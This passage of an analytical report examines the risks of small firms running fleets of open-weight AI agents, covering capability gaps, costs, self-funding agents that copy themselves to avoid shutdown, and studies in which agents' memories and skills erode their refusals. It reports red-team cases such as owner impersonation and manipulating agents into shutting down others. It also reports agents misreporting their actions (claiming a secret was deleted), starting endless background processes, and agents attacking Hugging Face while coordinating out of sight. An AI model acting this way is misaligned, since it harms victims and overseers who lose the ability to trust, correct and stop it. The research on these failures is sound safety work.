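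*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. It takes the best open-weight model's score on 3 December and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

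Both estimates may be too low. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a three-month gap would be nearly six. The post cautions that this result may be affected by how the private tests are run, since testers often reach open models through outside hosts, which may serve them in a degraded form.

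Open models' lag in months is a poor guide to what an operator can get done. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. It uses METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If the closed model managed twelve-hour tasks, the open one would manage tasks of about seven hours.

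Small operators often can't run the best open-weight models on their own machines. On the index that Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Pellworth's 27-billion-parameter model might therefore be closer to a year than three months behind the frontier. That lag hardly matters for writing sales letters, which models could do well years ago, but it matters much more for breaking into computers.

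### The lag in cyber capability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

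AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The results also don't show whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded.

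Later tests do not show the gap closing. On 16 October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

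Kapoor and Narayanan's "a few months" is therefore about right for general ability and somewhat low for cyber.

### How much work runs on open-weight models

The available data cover only parts of the market. OpenRouter, an intermediary, ranks the models its customers use. In August 2026, eight of its top ten models by tokens processed were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested supplier that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

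These rankings don't give the share of agents that use open models. OpenRouter's traffic includes ordinary chat, and its customers are people who want to switch between suppliers. The data leave out anyone who buys directly from OpenAI, which makes open models look more popular than they are. They also leave out Pellworth, which runs its own model, and that omission makes open models look less popular than they are.

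Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed developers. Of those who used open or closed models, 79 percent used open ones and 71 percent used closed ones, so half used both. But projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained most often about infrastructure costs, followed by security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment.

Use of open models seems to have grown because the models improved. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that DeepSeek's R1 caused great excitement in January 2025 but did no economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, a small operator can now replace a lab's model with an open one for much ordinary work.

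### What a fleet costs to run

Providers charge by the token, and agents use many tokens because they reread their instructions and notes at every step. In March 2026, according to Computer Weekly, NVIDIA head Jensen Huang said he had heard of an OpenClaw agent that used 50 million tokens in a day. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $50, so he said the agent would have to earn $51 "to stay alive". At the same price, 400 agents each using that much would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year.

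Open models can be much cheaper. AISI lists what a 100-million-token run of its simulated attack costs with several models, at developers' advertised July prices. The table applies those costs to Huang's example.

| Model or example | Cost per million tokens | One agent per day | 400 agents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's example | $1.00 | $50 | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $0.85 | $42.50 | $17,000 |
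| GLM-5.2 | $0.46 | $23 | $9,200 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.012 | $0.60 | $238 |

DeepSeek has since raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level in August, according to Mozilla, and cut prices again in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Even if the whole bill had risen to 4.6 times its old level, the 400 agents would cost about $1,100 a day. DeepSeek V4-Pro is also a weaker attacker than GLM-5.2, so the lowest token price does not always give the lowest cost per result.

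The newest closed models cost far more. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output and a discounted 20 cents per million for text it has recently read. If an agent's 50 million daily tokens consisted of 40 million repeated, 5 million new and 5 million written by the model, the agent would cost $248 a day, and a fleet of 400 would cost almost $100,000 a day.

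Few sales agents would use that much. An agent that took 50 steps a day and read 20,000 tokens of instructions and notes at each step would use a million tokens a day. At GLM-5.2's rate, 400 such agents would cost $184 a day. Reading every change they made to their skills would cost the €600 a day calculated earlier. Supervision would then cost more than computing, making it an obvious place for a firm to save money. Pellworth pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens, but it has the same temptation to cut supervision.

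### When an agent can pay for itself

Costs matter more to an agent that has no employer to pay them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of such an agent. It acts without a person overseeing it. It obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It changes its strategies or tools when conditions change. The paper considers only agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, such as surviving or making money.

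An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so the paper describes four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host or account, however much money it has |
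| 3. Persistent through copying | Buys new servers and moves its keys, memory and instructions to them | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single company or authority can stop it alone |

Pellworth's fleet is at level 1 even if it makes a profit, because the firm controls the bank account and the machines. An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own money and its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

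E(*R*) ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

Inference means running the model. Tools include paid data and software, cloud means rented servers and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. Revenue and costs must cover the same period, such as a day.

Huang's $51 covers only inference. If the agent also spends $5 a day on tools, $2 on a server, $1 on fees and $10 on retries, a fifth of its $50 inference bill, it has to earn $68 a day to break even. With DeepSeek V4-Pro at July's prices, and retries still at a fifth of inference, it would have to earn only $8.72. Almost all of that would cover costs other than the model, so further cuts in token prices would barely help. A fleet of 400 such agents would have to earn $27,200 a day in the first case and about $3,500 in the second.

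Qu and colleagues expect these agents to keep their money in cryptocurrency, which requires no legal identity and which some model and server providers already accept. They describe three ways to divide the income: every copy could keep its own earnings, all copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep what it needs and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the second and third to appear first because developers profit from them. A developer who shares the wallet could also cut off the agents' funding by emptying it. Investigators who can follow the payments may therefore be able to identify a person behind early self-funding agents.

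### What agents can earn

The best evidence on paid work is the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance jobs by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including architectural plans, advertisements and data analysis, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

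When the test began in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of freelance projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 percent. Arguments that agents cannot earn money because they fail 97 percent of freelance jobs therefore rely on outdated results.

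Even an agent with a high success rate can lose money. The median project in the test paid $200. If Fable 5.2 attempted such projects and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would earn about $83 per attempt on average. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project. An agent that earned $83 per attempt and spent that whole budget would lose about $67 per attempt on average. In 2025 the expected income was $5 per attempt, and the budget was up to $30.

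But some projects paid much more than the median, which raised the average to $633. If Fable 5.2 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn an average of about $261 per attempt, well above the $150. We can't tell from the overall score whether it did. An agent would make money by choosing its jobs well. Human freelancers' prices might also fall once many agents competed for the same work.

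The agent would also have to find the clients. The projects in the index come with a brief and all the necessary files, and the test excludes jobs that require talking to the client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks this self-contained cannot show whether AI could take over a whole profession. Agents also struggle to judge their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that rated about 18 percent of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while people accepted only 6 percent. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake a view of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. Clients would soon complain if an unsupervised agent sold them such work.

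All these leading scores belong to closed models. Nobody has established how far open models trail on freelance work, but if the gap were three to seven months there too, the best open model in November would have succeeded on between 4 and 16 percent of projects, earning an average of $8 to $32 per attempt at a $200 job. The highest-earning agent would then depend on an account that Anthropic can close, and an agent running on its own copy of the weights would have much more trouble covering its costs.

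Documented cases of agents that fund themselves are few and partial. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents with wallets compete and reproduce. Most such projects depend on one source of income, usually issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value comes mainly from attention. Another agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and, according to its maker, brought in about $200 in a week before costs. That is about $29 a day, enough to buy 50 million tokens at GLM-5.2's price in the table above but not at Huang's price.

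The paper says that nobody has yet built a fully self-sovereign agent, that agents still make too many errors over long jobs, and that they can damage their own abilities when they modify themselves. It argues that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, because one reliable kind of work could pay for the rest. The Remote Labor Index has risen since then, which makes this more plausible. But the paper's claim that self-sovereign agents are a "near-term possibility" still relies on abilities that different systems have shown separately, with no example of one agent that had them all.

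### Criminal use

Agents may earn more from illegal work than from writing blog posts. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift into spam or phishing even if its developer never intended it. Criminals can also tell agents to commit crimes, and some already do so with freely available tools. AND Magazine's *AI keeps crossing lines*, relying on a report in USA Today, says that on 13 November 2026 the FBI warned of hackers using an open-source agent framework for security testing to automate intrusions, from first surveying a target to stealing its data. The attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

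The warning is good evidence that criminals use such tools, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed or which models they use. An open-source harness can use a model that runs on a lab's servers, so labs may still be able to detect some of these attacks.

In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had made the fixes public but not yet delivered them to users. An attack that worked on a thousand people would cost about a dollar per victim. The result weakens the argument that a lab's head start gives defenders time to repair their software, because an open model can use a published fix to find the flaw before users have installed the fix.

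## What happens when agents change themselves and act in numbers

Pellworth's fleet could become less safe than the model it started from even if nobody changes the weights again, either because the agents keep changing their notes and skills or because 400 of them work at once. Researchers have studied self-modification fairly thoroughly in laboratories, but they have much less evidence on large numbers of agents working at once.

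### Agents that learn from harmless work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean changes an agent makes to itself that lead to harm nobody intended. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked on standard programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for malicious code. It refused 54.4 percent of these requests, down from 99.4 percent without the strategies, even though the model's weights had not changed.

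It isn't obvious why notes on fixing software would make an agent more willing to write malware. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks on simulated websites and in simulated households, then gave them harmful tasks. On all three tests, all seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before they had this experience. In a test of browser agents, the rate rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 62 to 76 percent for Qwen3-32B, the model closest in size to Pellworth's.

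A longer prompt can confuse a model whatever it contains, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 percent, almost its original level, so the content of the memories had caused the change. They recorded how to complete a task but rarely when to stop, and giving the agent more of them at once made it less safe. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless requests.

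An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from success. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved well until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that it gave refunds to earn good ratings. This experiment is the closest match to Pellworth's false deadlines. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the timing is rough.

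The researchers also wrote misleading histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. With these histories in memory, the agents took a harmful action in 71.8 percent of cases on average. Without the histories, they never did. The experiment shows how much damage a misleading record can do, but not how often ordinary work produces one. One remedy is to delete the memory, though the operator would also lose anything useful the agent had learned. In a separate test, *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents behaved unsafely much less often once the testers removed their memory.

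### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested saved skills in four harnesses, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, all with the same model. In each run, an agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three, and updated its skills after each group. The researchers then wiped everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session, so any new harm had to come from the skills.

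In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save the script as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows this saved skill and sends the settings out, although the same request is safe without the skill.

The researchers tried 21 combinations of harness and skill-writing method. All 21 produced unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Learning also improved the agents' harmless work in 15 of the 21. An operator who checked only whether the work improved would probably have kept the unsafe skills.

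When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent on average. They ended their tests with harmless requests, so this result doesn't contradict that of Zhao and colleagues, who ended theirs with harmful ones. An agent that has only ever sold coffee is unlikely to start leaking data during an ordinary sale, but it may still be more likely to obey a stranger's email that tells it to leak data.

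Just three malicious tasks raised harm from 16.0 to 35.3 percent in two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, and six more raised it only to 41.3 percent. But half of the learning tasks in the main experiment were malicious, a far larger share than a sales fleet would normally meet. On OpenClaw, the researchers tested five outside methods for creating skills, not its built-in Skill Workshop, so the results don't give a failure rate for OpenClaw's default settings.

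### Tools, workflows and weights

Agents also write small programs, or tools, for their own use. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair might ask an agent to unpack an archive, which could lead it to write and save a tool. The second asked for the same thing under riskier conditions, such as with an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check. That figure isn't compared with the rate for agents that write a new tool each time, so it doesn't show that saving tools made the agents less safe.

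The agents did even worse with other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28 percent of the time. That rose to 69.0 percent when the researchers added an instruction to check for safety first, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through.

In another experiment, a system called AFlow changed the code that coordinates several calls to a model. It began with a single call and tried to improve the code over 20 rounds of programming problems. The best version made three attempts at each problem and then picked one. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent because the last step tended to pick the most detailed attempt, such as a complete malware program over a harmless imitation.

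This is a problem for the advice that operators should read the changes their agents make, because an employee could read AFlow's final code carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Pellworth would have to test how the agent behaves, for example by sending it the same fifty harmful requests before and after each important change.

AFlow's own search program stayed fixed, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, rewrites its own code, including the code it uses to make more changes. Shao and colleagues didn't test a system of that kind, so their result is weak evidence about an agent that can rewrite its whole harness.

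The researchers tested models that retrain themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Every version they tested became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A second system, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Pellworth's case is different because people chose the data for its extra training, but the finding is still a good reason to run the test Pellworth skipped, which checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training.

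### How much the safeguards restored

The table compares the damage with what a safeguard recovered. Each row comes from a different test, so percentages can't be compared across rows.

| What changed | What the test counted | Before | After | With a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past successes | Cases with a harmful action | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
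| Workflow code | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Skills on OpenClaw | Harmless tasks that caused harm | 1.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% |

The first three safeguards were short added instructions, such as a reminder that memories are only for reference. They helped, but none came close to restoring the original level. Extra safety training did little for a model that had retrained itself, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

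The safeguard for skills worked much better. Mao and colleagues had a second model check each new skill and delete the unsafe steps, and their software later retired skills that had led to harm. But with this safeguard, the agents completed only 40.7 percent of the harmless tasks in the new session, compared with 53.3 percent without it. With a variant that also checked whether a repaired skill still worked, they completed 52.0 percent, and the harm rate was 5.3 percent.

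SecureClaw, an existing rule-based security add-on for OpenClaw, did about as well in the same comparison. With SecureClaw, harm occurred in seven of 150 tasks, against six for the researchers' own method, and the agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks. This may be the paper's most useful result for a small operator, who could install SecureClaw today.

### Two weeks with six live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on separate rented servers. Each agent had a memory, an email account, access to Discord and permission to run commands. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases and several attacks that failed.

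Some of the failures took no technical skill to cause. An agent called Ash sent a stranger a list of 124 emails after he said that time was running out. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher also asked Ash to keep a secret and delete an email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server.

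One researcher took over an agent called Ash by changing their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the name belonged to a different account. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. Ash deleted its memory and instruction files and let the researcher reassign control. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner before someone found this weakness, and a real attacker could keep trying too. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would help services recognise agents, but an agent also needs a reliable way to recognise its owner.

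In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and wrote a skill for coordinating with each other. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost six cents at $1 per million tokens. In a related and more worrying test, the agent Ash was asked to monitor a file. It started two background programs that would never stop and reported that the setup was complete.

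The study looked for weaknesses and did not measure how often they occur. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents had far fewer restrictions than a careful operator would set. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to publish a message designed to make other agents give away their identifiers, even when a researcher hid the instructions in code or in a picture. This experiment is the closest of all these to a small operator's real fleet, but the agents had no customers and no business to run.

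### How trouble spreads between agents

In a cascade, one agent's failure causes failures in others. A researcher in the same study persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. The bad rules had then reached Jarvis, although that alone doesn't prove that Jarvis would have followed them.

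Useful knowledge spreads the same way. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two adjusted the method when it failed on Mira's server. If Pellworth stopped its agents from sharing skills, it would block both kinds of lesson.

Agents can make the same error without any contact with each other. If Pellworth gives the same faulty skill to all 150 of its trading agents, they may all misread the same price at once. A second model that checks their work could miss the mistake too, particularly if it comes from the same developer and learned from similar data.

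Agents collude when they coordinate at someone else's expense. Suppose a Pellworth agent and a rival's agent both learn that whenever one offers a discount, the other matches it. Both might stop offering discounts, and the shops would pay more, even though neither agent had sent a message that looked like an agreement. The live study contains no example of this, but it shows agents coordinating for a good purpose. One agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

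Who can do anything about such failures depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Inside Pellworth, the firm governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. On a marketplace with agreed rules, Pellworth controls only its own agents and needs the marketplace to deal with the rest. On the open internet, nobody is in charge of the whole system.

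The failures they worry about include agents that hide messages from their monitors and problems that develop faster than people can step in. Their report draws a framework from existing research and includes no experiments, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how these failures happen. It still raises a difficulty for operator liability, because an operator could take every precaution with its own agents and yet be part of a failure that none of its controls could have stopped.

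### What Spore.fun and Moltbook can show

Spore.fun, the project whose agents hold wallets and reproduce, launched in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that its agents issue tokens to pay their running costs, and that the system runs on a type of secure hardware that can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who deployed the agent. In general, an agent of this type freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can restart it by adding money, even years later.

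Hu and Fangting cite a field study in which some Spore.fun agents survived and others died out, agents exploited quirks of the platform, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. Nobody has to intend such changes. An agent that makes money can pay for successors, whether it earned the money through good work or a loophole, so agents that use the loophole may become more common over time.

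But their paper is speculative design about agents whose owners have died. Its summary of the field study contains no figures and leaves out how much people steered the agents and whether later generations were more harmful. Agents that depend on selling tokens also face different pressures from agents that sell coffee to shops.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is much larger, with 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira and colleagues. Registration doesn't show who decides what an agent posts. After wiping its email setup, Ash published a long account of the incident on Moltbook, including lessons it claimed to have learned. Ash's owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, though the post reads like private reflections. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

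A person prompted that post, and Ash chose most or all of the words. Nobody knows whether a person was also behind the accusation. One example doesn't show what share of Moltbook's activity people directed. To find out, researchers would need the instructions that operators gave their agents, as well as more public posts. Until someone collects those instructions, Moltbook is poor evidence that millions of agents can organise themselves.

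### How small risks add up over 400 agents

None of these studies followed a working business fleet, so nobody knows how often an agent like Pellworth's fails on an ordinary day. An assumed figure can still show how numbers matter. If each agent has a probability *p* of a serious failure on any day, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among *n* agents over *d* days is

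1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *d*).

Suppose *p* is one in 10,000. A single agent then has a 3.6 percent chance of failing within a year, which many owners would accept. With 400 agents, the chance of at least one failure is 3.9 percent every day and about 70 percent over 30 days. Pellworth should expect 14 or 15 failures a year. If each cost €500, the firm could treat the total of about €7,300 a year as a running cost.

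Pellworth's agents probably don't fail independently, because they share a model, a harness and many of their skills. An attacker who finds a message that fools one agent can send it to the other 399. At the opposite extreme from independence, all the agents fail together or not at all, still with a probability of one in 10,000 a day. The average cost is again €7,300 a year. But the firm would lose nothing in most years, and about once in 27 years it would lose €200,000 in a day, which is everything it owns.

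A real fleet would fall somewhere between the two cases. Its owner could easily misjudge the danger, because the second case would usually produce several quiet years. The probability may also change over time. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents that became less safe as they gained experience did not recover on their own.

Pellworth could reduce the shared risk without reading every change. If it gave each new skill to ten agents a week before giving it to the rest, a fault that appeared in that week would cost €5,000 instead of €200,000. By default, however, new skills in OpenClaw take effect immediately.

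## Whether small operators comply and fleets can be traced and stopped

Pellworth could try each new skill on ten agents first, but only if somebody there changed OpenClaw's default settings. It is hard to see whether small operators take such precautions. The best evidence comes from early 2026, when a security company searched the internet for OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach.

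### Exposed OpenClaw installations

An OpenClaw owner can direct the agents from a control panel, a web page meant only for the owner. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, from 9 February 2026, describes a search for these pages across the internet. Researchers first searched for the page's title and found 24,034 installations. Within a day they had found 40,214, partly because the number was rising and partly because they had switched to searching for the page's claw-shaped icon. Anyone who takes over a panel gains access to whatever the agent can use, such as saved passwords, files and messaging accounts.

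The search also suggested that most owners had not installed recent security fixes. On 29 January OpenClaw fixed three serious flaws, one of which let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link, even when outsiders could not reach the panel. The project adopted its current name at the same time, so the page title showed whether a panel was running an older version. Of 23,505 working panels, 78 percent still had an older name, up to eleven days after the fixes were released. Many offices take longer than that to install fixes, but code for exploiting these flaws was already public.

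The totals are less reliable. SecurityScorecard sells security services. Its page also draws on a live feed, so some figures have changed since publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 63 percent of installations were vulnerable, while the page now gives 35.4 percent for flaws that let an attacker take over the machine. The page also links 53,300 installations to earlier breaches, although it counts only 42,900 addresses in total. A news report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gave a much higher total. These figures support little more than a rough estimate of tens of thousands of exposed installations.

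Such counts usually fall as people install patches. This one kept rising because new people kept adopting the software, according to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The growth therefore doesn't show that existing owners ignored the problem.

The search missed every installation behind a firewall. By April OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), but nobody knows how many it had in February, so we can't work out what share of owners were careless. Some of the exposed panels may have had good passwords. A scan also can't show whether an owner limits an agent's spending, reads its logs or approves its skills, and those controls matter more for a fleet like Pellworth's.

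Carelessness only partly explains the exposed installations. According to SecurityScorecard, OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet unless the owner changed a setting. The company also found 45 percent of the exposed installations on Alibaba Cloud and suspected that customers were reusing insecure templates. A safer default would have protected thousands of people who never read a security warning. Precautions also make OpenClaw less useful, since it works best with complete access to its owner's digital life (Krebs on Security, 2026).

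Regulators reacted quickly. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority warned people and organisations not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental systems, especially on computers that hold sensitive data. It reminded organisations that EU privacy law lets regulators suspend data processing, make unannounced inspections and impose fines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* (2026). China's computer emergency centre also criticised OpenClaw's weak default settings, as ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported in March. We can't tell from either warning how many people changed anything in response.

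### What the makers of agents disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the companies that make agents, not the people who run them. They collected public information on 30 widely used products, with 45 fields for each, and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Only four products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Most products did not disclose by default that they were AI.

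A small firm that wanted to choose a safe agent would often have little information to go on. The Index measures openness more than safety, because a company can test its product thoroughly and publish nothing, and the researchers did not run tests of their own. It also leaves out most of what small operators build. To be included, a product had to be available to the public, be usable without software engineering skills, and have either a large audience or a major company behind it. Pellworth's fleet would not qualify because it is private.

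Staufer and colleagues also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62 percent said they were at least experimenting with agents. The survey measured how many companies use agents, not how carefully they oversee them. Measuring oversight would require asking a random sample of small firms who reads the logs, who approves changes and how they would stop their agents, and even then the worst operators would be the least likely to answer.

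### Tracing an agent to its operator

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Within days, Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, concluded that it ran on OpenClaw and noted the crabs and lobsters in its profile. That didn't identify the operator, because many thousands of people use OpenClaw. Shambaugh found other accounts connected to the agent, including one on Moltbook, but nobody had claimed the agent when PC Gamer published *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

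Later in February the operator came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarizes Shambaugh's own account, says the operator described an agent that ran on a schedule with very little supervision and used models from several providers. So nobody traced this agent. Because the operator remained unnamed, Shambaugh still had no one to sue, and the evidence about the agent's setup is that person's word.

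Even knowing the operator's name might not have settled who was to blame. OpenClaw's standard files include a description of the agent's character, with a note to the agent that the file is "yours to evolve". Either the operator or the agent could have edited it to make the agent more aggressive. Shambaugh considers it entirely possible that the agent treated his refusal as an attack on its identity and retaliated without being told to, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. An investigator would need the file's earlier versions and a record of who changed them.

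In the RubyGems case, outside researchers attributed the hostile packages to OpenAI's agents. About six months after the May attack, Dickinson Wright could report only that OpenAI was investigating. The researchers' clues, such as the letters "oai" in some package names, were fairly weak, because anyone can put those letters in a name, including someone who wants OpenAI blamed.

Tracing the Hugging Face breach took much less time. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR later counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged on an unauthorised message board, details that Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own logs.

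Attribution was about as easy as it gets here, because a lab was running its own fleet on its own computers. OpenAI had staff who could investigate, had the agents' records, and was willing to publish an answer. But it had missed the planning as it happened, according to a WIRED report that the investor Tunguz cites. If Pellworth's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the only records of their side of the attack would have been in Pellworth's office, where nobody reads them. An operator who had rented a server under a false name could have deleted those records.

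Insecure installations make tracing even harder. If a criminal takes over a hobbyist's agent, the agent will act through the hobbyist's accounts, and investigators may suspect the hobbyist instead. Internet addresses can also mislead investigators. SecurityScorecard's *Resource Library* (2026) describes CanOworms, a network of 633 rented servers that relays traffic for dozens of customers, so a victim sees the relay's address instead of the attacker's. Nobody has publicly identified the person who runs it.

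### ARTEX and ordinary detective work

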